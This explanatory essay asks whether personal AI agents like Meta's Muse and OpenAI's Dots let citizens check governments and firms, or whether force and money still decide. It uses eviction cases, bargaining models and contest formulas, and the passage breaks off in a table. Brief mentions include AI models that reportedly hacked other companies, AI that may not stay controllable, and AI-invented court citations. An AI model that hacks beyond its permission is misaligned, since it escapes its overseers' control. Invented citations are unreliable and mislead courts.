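# Civilian AI access versus state and corporate control of force and resources

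## What the dispute is about

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that works for one person. It gives advice and, with permission, uses that person's accounts to do things like send email, fill in forms and pay for things. Companies began selling such assistants to the general public in 2026. Some people in the AI industry expect that giving every citizen a capable, obedient assistant would keep governments and large companies in check. Others answer that political power depends on armed force, money and infrastructure, and that the people who control these will have AI too.

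An eviction case shows where the two sides disagree. Lynn White, a tenant in California, was behind on her rent, faced an eviction notice and lost a jury trial. She had been working with a local tenant advocacy network, but turned instead to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and the AI search platform Perplexity, and represented herself. According to Tangermann's *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer*, which draws on NBC News reporting, she overturned the notice after several months of litigation and avoided tens of thousands of dollars in penalties. One case cannot show how often this happens, or whether a human lawyer would also have won.

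Suppose a tenant in White's position has a much better AI adviser but faces a much stronger opponent, a company that owns the whole building, employs the guards in the lobby and has AI of its own. The adviser still helps her a good deal. It checks the notice against the housing code, finds the missed deadline, drafts the reply overnight and works out which settlement offer she should refuse. She no longer loses because she could not afford legal advice. But the company still owns the building and directs the guards, and it can withstand two years of litigation more easily than she can. If the judge rules against her, officers with the legal right to use force will carry out the order, however good her advice was.

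Landlords already use the same tools. CPS Homes' *Tenants, ChatGPT and the Private Rented Sector* (2026), a British letting agent's account of AI-written letters from tenants, says landlords are "undoubtedly" using ChatGPT. It does not always help them. Hell Gate's *Queens Judge Fines Landlord's Attorney For Using 'Incoherent' AI Slop* describes a case in Queens, New York, in which a couple sued their 80-year-old tenant for more than $40,000 in unpaid rent. Their attorney cited fake court cases that an AI system had probably invented, and the judge fined him. The attorney said he had been the victim of a hack. A University of Sussex piece on renters argues that AI gives renters legal information, but landlords still have the advantage in legal strategy because their solicitors know which arguments will hold and which claims are not worth pursuing. Better models may well close that gap, but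 landlords would still own the buildings.

*Access* means being able to use an AI system, regardless of who owns it or can withdraw it. *Control* means being able to decide who may use a system or resource, for what, and when that use ends. The tenant has access to her flat, but the company controls it, within the limits of tenancy law. Similarly, she may use her AI assistant every day, but the business that runs it sets the terms.

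*Leverage* is the ability to make another party change course because it would lose something by refusing. Suppose the building has 200 flats at equal rents. If the tenant alone withholds her rent, the company loses half a percent of its income from the building and can ignore her. If 120 tenants withhold theirs, it loses 60 percent and may struggle to pay its lenders. Her assistant can write to the other 119 in an evening, but they may not be willing to take the risk of joining her.

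*Conversion* is the step from better thinking or advice to money, organisation, legal results or physical means. White's advice was converted into a legal result when it led to a court ruling. Letters to the neighbours are converted into organisation if they lead to a rent strike. Even a brilliant legal memo is not converted if the tenant has no time or money to act on it. Sociologists describe a similar process in whole societies. Who Rules America, a website run by the sociologist G. William Domhoff, compares power to energy, since economic power can turn into political power and military power can conquer political power. Much of the disagreement over personal assistants is about whether advice can be converted into power, and how much of it is lost in the process.

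### Power in law and in fact

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out its will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Power in this sense comes in degrees, and a good lawyer adds to it. An excellent AI adviser could too, since Weber allowed that any personal quality or combination of circumstances might put someone in a position to impose his will. The difficulty lies in overcoming resistance. A tenant's success against a landlord who would rather settle is weak evidence that the tenant could prevail against one who is determined not to settle.

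Weber defined the state by its staff's successful claim to a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. He added that states usually govern by other methods and use force as a last resort when those fail. The eviction follows this pattern. Letters, hearings and offers come first, and both parties bargain knowing what the officers may do at the end.

A later sociologist, Michael Mann, asked where power comes from. Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, names four sources, each partly independent of the others:

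- Ideological power draws on people's need for meaning, shared norms and ritual.
- Economic power draws on the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume the produce of nature.
- Military power is the organised use of violence.
- Political power is the state's central regulation of a territory.

The landlord's power is mainly economic. The court's is political and backed by armed officers. Outside the courtroom, the tenant's best resource may be ideological, if enough people in the city think it shameful to put a family on the street in January. Most social theorists work with these three sources of power, as Hall and Schroeder point out in *An Anatomy of Power*. Mann's distinctive step was to treat military power as a fourth. Separating military from political power is useful because whoever commands the soldiers or armed machines may not be the person the law puts in charge.

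Knowledge is missing from the list, and Mann explains why in his remarks on science. He distinguishes collective power, which people gain by cooperating, from distributive power, which some people exercise over others. He argues that science has enormously increased collective power but confers very little distributive power, because its techniques, such as nuclear power, usually end up serving those who already hold economic, political or military power. The sociologist Ralph Schroeder disagrees and treats science as a major autonomous structure of modern society, alongside the market and the state. A personal AI assistant doesn't fit neatly into either account, because it gives expert technique directly to people who may hold no other kind of power. Mann's argument doesn't settle what they could do with it.

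The economists Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) draw a related distinction in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*. They separate *de jure* power, which political institutions assign, from *de facto* power, which comes from force, wealth or the ability to organise, whatever the law says. A group without any constitutional standing may still revolt, hire mercenaries, win over the army or stage costly but peaceful protests. Its de facto power depends partly on its members' capacity to act together even though each would gain by staying at home and letting the others take the risk. Medieval peasants sometimes managed to do this. De facto power also depends on economic resources, which pay for force and for more effective use, or misuse, of existing institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues concentrate on resources, on the ground that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory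 of when groups succeed in acting together. This gap matters here because an AI assistant might plausibly provide cheap help with organising.

The tenant's lease and the housing code give her de jure rights. If a guard changes the locks tonight, he may well be breaking the law, but she will still be locked out until a court acts.

The two kinds of power reinforce each other over time. In a model proposed by Acemoglu and colleagues, political institutions determine de jure power in a given period, and the distribution of resources determines de facto power. Together, the two kinds of power determine economic institutions such as property rights, which affect growth and the distribution of resources in the next period. The people who hold power now also shape future political institutions, so the rich tend to stay powerful. But shocks, including changes in technology, may shift the balance.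 In England during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, for example, a changing land market and the expansion of Atlantic trade enriched landowners and merchants until they could challenge the king. Optimists about personal assistants can read this as a precedent, though sceptics can object that the merchants had gained wealth, not just access to a new technology.

### Personal assistants at the end of 2026

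Chatbots answer questions, while newer products called agents also carry out tasks. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) illustrates the difference with email. A chatbot helps draft a reply, whereas an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out how the user would want to answer, and send the reply. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, launched its agent Muse on September 8, 2026, at first only for adults in the United States. Meta says Muse can open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate on the user's behalf.

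OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot keeps working after the user closes the app, and OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses (Keverenge 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, but purchases through ChatGPT's payment feature need the user's approval (Ortiz 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday uses such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, preparing a refund request and watching several websites for flats within a budget, which the tenant's assistant could do while helping her defend her current home.

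More people can now get such an assistant. In early December, OpenAI brought Dots to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland for the first time, Forlini reports. Muse users can message their agent in WhatsApp as well as in its own app, according to Ortutay. Wide availability doesn't mean that many people use these assistants, let alone for anything as serious as a lawsuit.

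Until recently, price kept many people out. Dots required a subscription of at least $100 a month until December 2, when OpenAI opened them to subscribers on its $20 plan. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also introduced a $500 monthly plan on the day it launched Dots. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more.

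The auction would sell *compute*, the chips and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute explains much of the pricing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that Dots went first to the more expensive plan partly because they need so much of it. OpenAI says the cheaper offer became possible because its models had become more efficient, with the recent GPT-6.2 Sol costing about one-seventh as much on harder everyday tasks as GPT-6 Astra, its top model at the time of the launch. OpenAI still expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report that Forlini cites. A $20 subscriber therefore depends on two things they have no say over, engineering progress and investors' willingness to keep funding the company.

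A *provider* is a company that runs an AI model on its own computers and sells or gives access to it. Each user of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, gets a separate virtual machine, which is a walled-off computer that exists in software on a larger one (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). The virtual machine holds both the agent and the user's data. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* that "Each person stays in control of their Muse". Users do direct what the agent does for them, but the provider keeps control in the stricter sense, which includes deciding when the use ends.

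The main alternative is an *open-weight model*. Anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) and run it without the developer's permission. Running it at home requires suitable hardware but no provider.

### What obedience is worth

The dispute about power would remain even if every AI assistant understood its user's wishes and carried them out faithfully and well. The landlord's AI would be as loyal as the tenant's, and so would the systems that work for the police and the tax office. People could still disagree about how much an obedient assistant is worth to someone who has few resources for it to work with. Real assistants make mistakes and refuse some requests, and whether engineers can make very capable AI systems reliably obey anyone is a large, separate problem.

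Some people, including Zuckerberg, argue that giving everyone AI lets people check each other, businesses and governments. Others argue that outcomes depend on force and resources, so AI will mostly strengthen those who already have wealth, armed force and the best AI systems. Rose Hadshar describes this danger in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A third view is that the value of access depends on what else citizens have, because an AI assistant can help them use their votes, work and property well but cannot replace these if governments and employers stop needing them.

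## The case that AI in everyone's hands checks concentrated power

New technologies have often reached governments and armies first, then companies, and ordinary people last. *Power to the people* (2025), by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, gives electricity, computers, flight and GPS as examples. Karpathy thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have spread in the opposite direction. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users when he wrote, and he judged that it was changing far more for individuals than for companies or governments. If he is right, wide access to AI narrows the gap between a citizen and an institution even when both use the same model.

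Karpathy gives three reasons why language models help individuals more than organisations. The main one is that a model can help with almost any subject, though its answers are shallow and sometimes wrong. An organisation already employs engineers, lawyers, analysts and marketers, so a model only slightly improves what it can already do. A person is an expert in one field at most, and with a model she can make sense of a contract, write a small program or analyse some data without hiring anyone. Organisations also face harder problems, since their work has to fit old software, security rules and regulations, and a mistake can be expensive. Finally, large organisations change slowly because departments compete for control, staff need retraining and bureaucracy delays new tools.

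A tenant facing eviction fits this account well. She had no one to advise her and can now consult an AI, while her landlord already had a solicitor, who may now draft letters a little faster.

The tenant can gain more from AI than the landlord and still be the weaker party. Suppose AI raises her from 1 to 5 and him from 8 to 9 on an invented scale of legal strength. The gap shrinks from 7 to 4, which may be enough for her to win the cases where he was plainly wrong. Karpathy's first two reasons also depend on models staying shallow and unreliable. A model that could do a lawyer's whole job would be very useful to the tenant, who needs one lawyer for a few months, but it might be worth more to a company that could keep a thousand copies busy all year.

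Karpathy's argument depends on extra money buying hardly any extra quality, as was the case in 2025. "Bill Gates talks to GPT 4o just like you do," he wrote, naming the ChatGPT model of the day. He thought several things could change this, including larger training runs, models that think for longer about each question, and many copies working on the same problem. Distillation, or training a small, cheap model to imitate a large one, counteracts them. Once money buys a dramatically better ChatGPT, Karpathy accepts that "things change", because large organisations can then buy more intelligence and rich families can buy better tutors for their children. OpenAI now sells its agents in plans at very different prices, though price alone doesn't show how much better the answers are.

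### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Karpathy was describing who had gained so far. Mark Zuckerberg goes further in Meta's August essay, claiming that wide distribution will make very powerful AI safe. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, within a few years. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports him saying that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks other people raise.

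Zuckerberg argues that because people disagree about what they want, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. It therefore could not be benevolent to everyone, however carefully its makers designed it. He looks for safety instead in competing interests that hold each other back, as they do under a democratic constitution. He supports this argument with three thought experiments.

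- If one person alone had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better counsel.
- If one person alone had superintelligent hacking skills, almost no computer system would be safe. If everyone had them, people would use them to find and repair the flaws in their own systems.
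- If one business alone had superintelligence, it would outcompete the rest. If all had it, more people could create new things and prosperity would spread further.

These examples work in different ways. When opposing lawyers are equally good, a lawsuit depends on the merits of the case, but also on the money and patience each party brings to it. In computer security, the result depends on whether defenders repair flaws faster than attackers find them, and a small clinic running old software may be slow. The business example is the most hopeful, because firms trade as well as compete, and many can gain at once. Equal AI still would not give a newcomer the warehouses or customers of an established firm.

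All three compare a world where one party has AI with a world where everybody has the same AI. It is more likely that everybody will have some and a few will have much more. Zuckerberg himself wants the police and the military to have more computing power than the public and, in some cases, better models.

Distributing AI widely checks concentrated power only if the assistants act for their users. Meta's essay therefore defines alignment, the AI industry's word for making systems pursue the right goals, as sharing the individual user's goals rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits. Zuckerberg complains that a rival's model refused to help someone write to parents at a school, saying that standardised testing was unethical. He also wants several leading developers whose models have different values. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a company to train powerful models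 and keep them for itself.

He admits that an AI system that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while still devoting the large majority of it to individuals' goals. The check on power would then depend heavily on how a few companies divide up their compute, and the ordinary users whose assistants are supposed to provide that check would have no say in the decision.

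### What critics said about the essay

Much of the criticism concerned Zuckerberg's motives. According to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg's 'personal superintelligence' pitch lands as a Rorschach test*, reactions were sharply divided and leaned towards suspicion, partly because the company behind Facebook and Instagram would be supplying an assistant that knows its user's health, money and relationships. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the technology journalist Casey Newton finds that the policy proposals match Meta's commercial interests. Faster approval of data centres would help the company build, limits on chip exports would hamper its Chinese competitors, and looser rules on training data would help it in court against writers and artists. Newton discloses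 that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a Meta rival.

A company can profit from saying something true, so these points are a reason to check the argument but don't refute it. Other critics did address the argument. Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, objects that equal access does not bring equal power, because the companies that own the data centres still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost, and Meta's planned auction of compute would favour those with the most to spend. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt argue similarly in the Lowy Institute's *No Mark Zuckerberg the future is not yet for everyone* that if Meta hands out powerful AI, its users may become more capable while Meta becomes more powerful. They recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access in poor countries as a matter of social and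 economic rights, and they judge that Facebook benefited most.

Open-weight models address part of this objection because they need no provider. On the day the essay appeared, Meta released one called Muse Glimmer that is small enough for a personal computer (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Chan and Ortutay quote Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agrees with Zuckerberg that open models are important but says that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's.

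Another objection is that Zuckerberg has misidentified the danger. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, asked Chan and Ortutay why Meta thinks anyone could control something far more capable than people, after AI models including Meta's own had hacked other companies. Newton likewise accuses Zuckerberg of turning safety into a question of who holds AI instead of whether anyone can control it. This is a strong objection to the essay as a safety plan. It matters less to the narrower question of what assistants would do for citizens if they were obedient, since the objection is that they won't be.

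Brandtzaeg also raises a problem that would remain even if AI assistants were perfectly obedient. People who can ask an assistant at any hour may stop asking neighbours, colleagues and friends of friends, and so lose the weak ties that provide much everyday help. They may also need those ties to act together. For example, a tenant who gets all her advice from an AI may never find out that the family upstairs has received the same notice.

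### Krier's bargaining agents

Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal AI assistants could let very large groups of strangers act together. He argues that this would protect them from powerful neighbours without a government having to step in each time.

Krier starts with what economists call an externality, a harm that one party's actions cause others, such as smoke from a factory. Governments usually respond with a ban, a tax or a limit that applies to everyone. Krier thinks such rules are clumsy because officials cannot know how much each household minds the smoke or what it would cost each factory to stop.

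The economist Ronald Coase proposed another solution. If bargaining were cheap and easy, the factory and its neighbour could make a private deal. If the smoke is worth more to the factory than clean air is to the neighbour, the factory can pay for the right to emit and both come out ahead. If clean air is worth more, the factory stops. Coase meant this as a benchmark for an imaginary world without *transaction costs*, which are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement. In the real world, two neighbours might still manage a deal, but these costs make one impossible for 10,000 households.

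Under Krier's proposal, AI agents would cut these costs to almost nothing. Each person's agent would learn what its user cares about and how much, and deal with other agents on the user's behalf. If a child in the house has asthma, the agent might charge diesel lorries a high price for using the street. A delivery company's agent would compare that price with the cost of a detour and choose. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, all the agents on the route would drop their prices to zero.

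Krier's most relevant example for concentrated power is a factory that wants to increase its emissions. The AI agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price on behalf of them all. Krier calls this "a powerful digital union" that can stand up to concentrated wealth.

Suppose the extra emissions would earn the factory $8 million and do $500 of harm to each of the 10,000 residents, or $5 million in all. If the residents have a legal right to refuse, any payment between $5 million and $8 million leaves both sides better off. If they settle on $6.5 million, each resident gets $650.

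Organising the residents also costs money. If it takes $400 to find, inform and sign up each one, the total is $4 million, which is more than the $3 million of gains from a deal, so nobody will arrange one. The residents can still legally refuse, but if enforcing that right takes a $20,000 lawsuit, no single household will sue over $500, and the factory can go ahead and pay nothing. If personal assistants cut the cost of organising to $2 per resident, the deal becomes worthwhile again.

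| Who holds the right | Cost of organising, per resident | What happens | Each resident | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | $0 | Factory pays $6.5m and emits | +$150 | +$1.5m |
| Residents | $400 | No deal; nobody sues; factory emits | −$500 | +$8m |
| Residents | $2 | Factory pays $6.5m and emits | +$148 | +$1.5m |
| Factory | $2 | Factory emits without paying | −$500 | +$8m |

In the last case, the law lets the factory emit. The residents would pay at most $5 million to stop it and the factory would want at least $8 million, so even a perfectly organised coalition gets nothing. That leaves the residents as badly off as when they have the right but cannot afford to organise. Cheaper organising therefore helps them only when they already have the right.

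Krier accepts this. He says bargaining works whichever side starts with the right, but the starting point decides who ends up richer. He would leave that starting point to existing law and democratic politics. He also accepts that wealth affects the prices people name. A poor farmer may sell cheaply because he needs cash now. Residents of a rich suburb might want $5,000 each to put up with the same smoke, so a factory looking for the cheapest site would still build in the poor district, though unlike today its residents would get paid. To limit the effect of wealth, Krier suggests publicly funded agents for people who can't afford them, and equal votes instead of payments on questions such as a neighbourhood's character.

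A resident may also demand a fortune because the deal cannot go ahead without him. Krier proposes that residents join a voluntary bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns these sums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same amount, so exaggerating does not bring a larger payment. People who repeatedly name absurd prices might also have to pay a tax on the value they claim.

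Equal payments also create a problem, however. Suppose one family has an asthmatic child and would need $5,000 to accept the factory's expansion. If the club must satisfy every member with equal payments, the price rises to $50 million and the deal fails. If it settles for $650 each, the family is $4,350 worse off than it would be without the expansion. Someone has to choose between these outcomes, however quickly the members can communicate.

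### When everyone has an agent

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) examine the same idea from an economic perspective in *The Coasean Singularity* and are more cautious about it. They agree that AI agents could sharply reduce the cost of searching, communicating and making contracts, but they consider the overall effect on people's welfare an open question.

Some of the expected effects of AI agents support the optimists. Most people buy a home perhaps once a decade, from sellers and real estate agents who do such deals all the time. An AI agent that draws on millions of past transactions could give the buyer comparable experience. It could also keep haggling after a person would want to stop, run many negotiations at once, and start looking for a summer rental 18 months ahead. Companies would find it harder to profit from customers' confusion, for instance by selling people the wrong phone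 contract.

Tailored job applications help the first few people who use agents to write them, but when everyone uses an agent and applications take no effort, employers receive so many that they struggle to pick the right candidate. An application used to show some real interest because it took an evening to write. The same could happen to objections sent to a planning office about the factory. Ten thousand letters once meant that thousands of people cared enough to write, but an official who knows that agents wrote them may give them less weight. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to deliberately bring back some cost, for example by charging for each post.

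They also warn that one person may use agents to pose as many people. In Krier's coalition, residents could invent neighbours to claim extra payments, and the factory could invent residents who ask for very little. A coalition of 10,000 therefore needs a reliable way to prove that it has 10,000 members, and whoever runs the identity system gains some power over the coalition.

Sellers will also adapt, perhaps by making their prices harder to compare or by using what an agent reveals about its user to charge that user more. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet made comparison easy, though many economists had expected them to disappear. Lower transaction costs make more deals possible, but Shahidi and colleagues find it unclear who would get the gains.

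Whose interests an agent serves depends partly on who supplies it. Five economists distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shop or website lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A borrowed agent is convenient and works smoothly with the site, but it may steer people towards whatever suits the owner. A user's own agent is more likely to act in the user's interest, but the site may slow it down or block it. One of the five economists, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has to decide how far to admit users' own agents.

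### What the case assumes

Karpathy, Zuckerberg and Krier all rely on people being able to convert access to AI into power. An agent can help people use leverage but does not supply it. In the factory example, conversion is easy because the residents have a legal right worth millions to the factory. Without that right, they would need other leverage, such as votes that the local council fears losing or work that the factory cannot do without.

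The case also assumes that both sides have AI of similar quality. Suppose the law requires only a majority to consent. A factory with much better AI might work out which 5,001 residents would accept the least, and sign them up one by one at $510 before the others had agreed on a price. It would pay about $2.6 million instead of $6.5 million, and almost half the residents would get nothing.

The coalition also lasts only as long as its members can use their agents, which for most people run on a provider's computers. Krier trusts competition to keep providers loyal, since customers can easily leave a bad one. That may hold for someone choosing between a dozen similar services, but it is less convincing for a resident who cannot transfer what her agent has learned about her over three years, or whose account stops working on the morning of the negotiation. Zuckerberg promises a private mode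 that would hide users' data even from Meta, but that alone would not keep their accounts open.

Finally, somebody has to enforce the agreement, because a factory that has paid for ten tonnes of emissions may release twenty. Krier hopes that much enforcement can become automatic, with software that holds the money until sensors confirm that the factory has stayed within the limit. If the factory refuses to comply, the residents still need a court that can compel it, which he calls a non-negotiable role for the state. He concedes that no outside court can hold the state itself to a bargain, a difficulty known as the political Coase theorem. He hopes that public records and automated audits would deter governments from breaking their word.

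## The case that force and resources decide

Sceptics about personal AI assistants start from the fact that a deal between a factory and 10,000 residents is worth little unless somebody can make the factory keep it. They say AI may improve how people argue, plan and negotiate, but when neither side will give way, the result depends on who can compel the other or hold out longer. Their argument has four premises.

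1. People who hold force, money and infrastructure can impose outcomes on people who do not.
2. Advice does not supply force, money or infrastructure.
3. The people who hold these things will have AI too, and can buy more of it.
4. AI raises the return on whatever someone already holds.

If all four hold, equal access to AI leaves citizens with no more relative leverage than before. They could still gain in other ways. A tenant with a good AI assistant might become healthier, better informed and better paid, but still be unable to stop her landlord from selling the building.

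### Objections to the premises

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith point out in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller combatants often gain ground on richer or larger ones, contrary to what the first premise suggests. A poorer contender has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into the struggle. A tenant may spend every evening trying to save her home, while the company treats her flat as one of 200. The richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough that a modest advantage in strength brings most of the winnings. The premise is therefore more reliable for an armed confrontation than for a rent dispute.

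Advice can also help people pool what they have. In Krier's factory example, a legal right that is useless to each household alone becomes valuable once the households' agents form a coalition. This narrows the second premise, because an assistant that cannot supply resources can still help people combine small ones, if they have some and are willing to risk them together.

Krier challenges the third premise by pointing out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. He expects the same to happen with agents, with $10,000 of legal work eventually costing pennies in computing. Until then, the publicly funded agents he suggests could be provided through vouchers modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, with generous funding for democratic decisions and health care but not for parking disputes. But a phone is a finished product, and a billionaire can still pay someone else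 to answer it. Karpathy accepts that large organisations may come to buy more artificial intelligence than individuals can. Whether the third premise holds depends on how much better the more expensive AI turns out to be.

The fourth premise conflicts with Karpathy's observation that AI helps most where people previously had no expertise. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes how large companies can use data that nobody else has to build better agents, win more users and so collect more data. It also describes how a start-up could do with a few people what used to take a large staff, if capable agents become widely available and the cost of running models keeps falling. The premise looks most plausible for assets that AI makes more productive and newcomers cannot quickly copy, such as warehouses, customer records and data centres.

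### A contest with no ceiling

Economists have a standard way to represent struggles between unequal sides. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discusses a formula from the economist Gordon Tullock in which each side's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the resources they commit. Hirshleifer applies this approach to lawsuits, strikes, election campaigns and battles. He notes that one could also multiply each side's resources by a number for how effective they are. AI can play the part of that number in a simple illustration:

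chance of winning = own resources × own AI multiplier ÷ the sum of resources × AI multiplier for both sides

Let a tenants' association have 10 units of resources and the company that owns the building 90. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Tenants | Company | Tenants' chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 × 1 = 10 | 90 × 1 = 90 | 10% |
| Equal AI | 10 × 5 = 50 | 90 × 5 = 450 | 10% |
| AI helps the tenants more | 10 × 5 = 50 | 90 × 2 = 180 | 22% |
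| AI helps the company more | 10 × 5 = 50 | 90 × 10 = 900 | 5% |

Only the ratio between the multipliers matters. AI that makes everyone five times as effective leaves the tenants at 10 percent. To have an even chance, they would need AI nine times as effective as the company's. If Karpathy's account of 2025 still holds, they are in the third row. Sceptics expect the fourth row, where the tenants' AI is as good as before and they lose ground only because the company's is better.

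Hirshleifer was more interested in a second formula, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' resources. He thought it fit contests where the weaker side has refuges or the winner gets tired, because a side that commits nothing can still keep something. In one of his examples, one side values the prize four times as highly as the other and commits about 66 units of resources, while the other commits nothing and still keeps about 7 percent of the prize.

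Equal AI access does the weaker side more harm under this formula. With the settings from Hirshleifer's example, tenants with 10 units against 90 have about a 4 percent chance of winning. If AI doubles both sides' effective resources, the gap grows from 80 to 160 and the tenants' chance falls below 0.2 percent. This is one way equal access could lower the weaker side's relative leverage instead of leaving it unchanged.

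Both calculations assume that each side commits everything it has. But the company might think a single flat is worth only 10 of its 90 units. If the tenant also commits 10 units and both sides have equal AI, she has an even chance under either formula. She loses that even chance if her case could set a precedent for the other 199 flats, because the company then has a reason to commit much more.

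### Contests where skill has a ceiling

Some disputes reward skill only up to a point. Once a benefits form is complete and correct, spending more money on it can't improve it. The ratio formula can be applied to such a case by scoring each side's handling from 0 to 1 and using the scores in place of resources. A tenant who scores 0.2 against a solicitor's 0.9 has a chance of winning of 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or 18 percent.

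Universal access does equalise this kind of contest. If everyone has an assistant that handles the case perfectly, both sides score 1, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning when the merits are evenly balanced. The tenant's score has risen by 0.8 and the landlord's by only 0.1. Even if he pays for a much more expensive AI than hers, it can't raise his score any further.

Disputes come close to this when the decision depends on a limited set of rules and documents. Examples include an appeal against a parking fine, an argument over a deposit, and a check on whether an eviction notice gives enough days. The formula without a ceiling fits better when either side can always usefully add more. A campaign can buy another week of advertising, and strikers can hold out for as long as their savings last. Lawsuits combine the two. Lynn White's eviction case ended in a legal ruling, which good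 advice can help to win, but she had to get through several months before it came.

A stronger party may be able to turn a dispute decided by documents into one decided by money. A landlord who would lose on the documents can appeal, demand more evidence or lobby for a different housing code, and each of these steps makes money matter more. Fixed fees, page limits and short deadlines have the opposite effect, so they would make an AI assistant more valuable to the tenant, but they don't help against a government that ignores the ruling.

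### Why cheap bargaining does not bind a ruler

Krier's proposal builds on the Coase theorem, which assumes that people who strike a bargain can hold each other to it. Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2002) examines what happens when one party is the ruler.

A political version of the theorem would predict that societies choose the policies that produce the most, whoever is in charge. A ruler whose policies were ruining the economy could always offer to adopt better ones in return for a share of the gains. Acemoglu thinks the evidence is against this. By the estimates he cites, income per person in North and South Korea was about $770 in 1950. Around half a century later, it was $12,152 in the South and $1,183 in the North. The North's leaders could have reformed and taken a share of a very large gain. Acemoglu argues that they knew how much their system harmed the population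 and kept it because it served them better than the alternative.

He argues that no deal is made because nobody could enforce it. The state enforces most contracts, so nobody can enforce a contract against the people who control the state. Either side could break the deal. A ruler who stays in power can break his promise to keep taxes low. If he steps down in return for a pension, the citizens can stop paying it, because he no longer has the power to make them.

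Acemoglu shows this with a model of citizens and a ruler. Each year, the citizens first decide how much to invest and whether to work openly or in an informal sector, where they produce less but the ruler cannot tax them. The ruler then sets the tax and can take everything they produced openly. If there were only one year, he would take it all. The citizens would expect this and work informally, leaving both sides worse off than they would be under a moderate tax. Personal AI assistants could quickly negotiate a moderate tax, but the citizens would still have no reason to believe the ruler would keep to it.

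Repeated dealing can partly replace an enforcer, because a ruler who seizes everything this year drives people out of the open economy and loses future taxes. In the model, the most productive arrangement survives if

1 − β ≤ α(1 − b)

β is how much weight the ruler gives next year compared with this year, so the left side measures his impatience. The right side is the yearly gain from working openly instead of informally, as a share of what open work produces. It depends on b, the productivity of the informal sector compared with the open one, and α, the share of open output left after the cost of the effort.

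If the gain is 0.25 and a ruler values next year at 90 percent of this year, his impatience is 0.1. That is less than the gain, so he keeps the bargain. If there is also a one-in-five chance each year that a rival overthrows him whatever he does, he values next year at only 72 percent. His impatience rises to 0.28, which is more than the gain, and the full bargain fails. Some investment may survive, but less than before.

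Insecurity makes this ruler worse because he may lose power even if he behaves well. But Acemoglu finds that a ruler behaves better when citizens can easily remove him for breaking the bargain, since he then has more to lose by cheating. In his model, this is where personal AI assistants could help most, by helping people notice a breach and making it easier to try to remove the ruler. The chance that the attempt succeeds is separate in the model, and in practice it depends heavily on whether soldiers and police obey the ruler, or whether he still needs them.

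### An experiment with promises

In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) tested a simplified version of this model on 160 students at an Argentine university. The computer randomly made each student a ruler or a citizen, although the instructions called them only player 1 and player 2. The citizen chose how hard to work, and the ruler could tax away everything the work produced. The ruler could also give up the power to tax in return for a payment.

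The ruler and citizen exchanged promises about the tax and the payment before the citizen chose. Galiani and colleagues varied how likely the computer was to enforce these promises. Each student stayed in one of four treatments for two practice rounds and four paid ones, and never had the same partner twice in a row. Each point in the paid rounds was worth $5.18. The table shows the average points that ruler and citizen earned together in each round.

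| Which promises were binding | Predicted joint points | Actual joint points | Rulers who gave up power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.51 | 10% |
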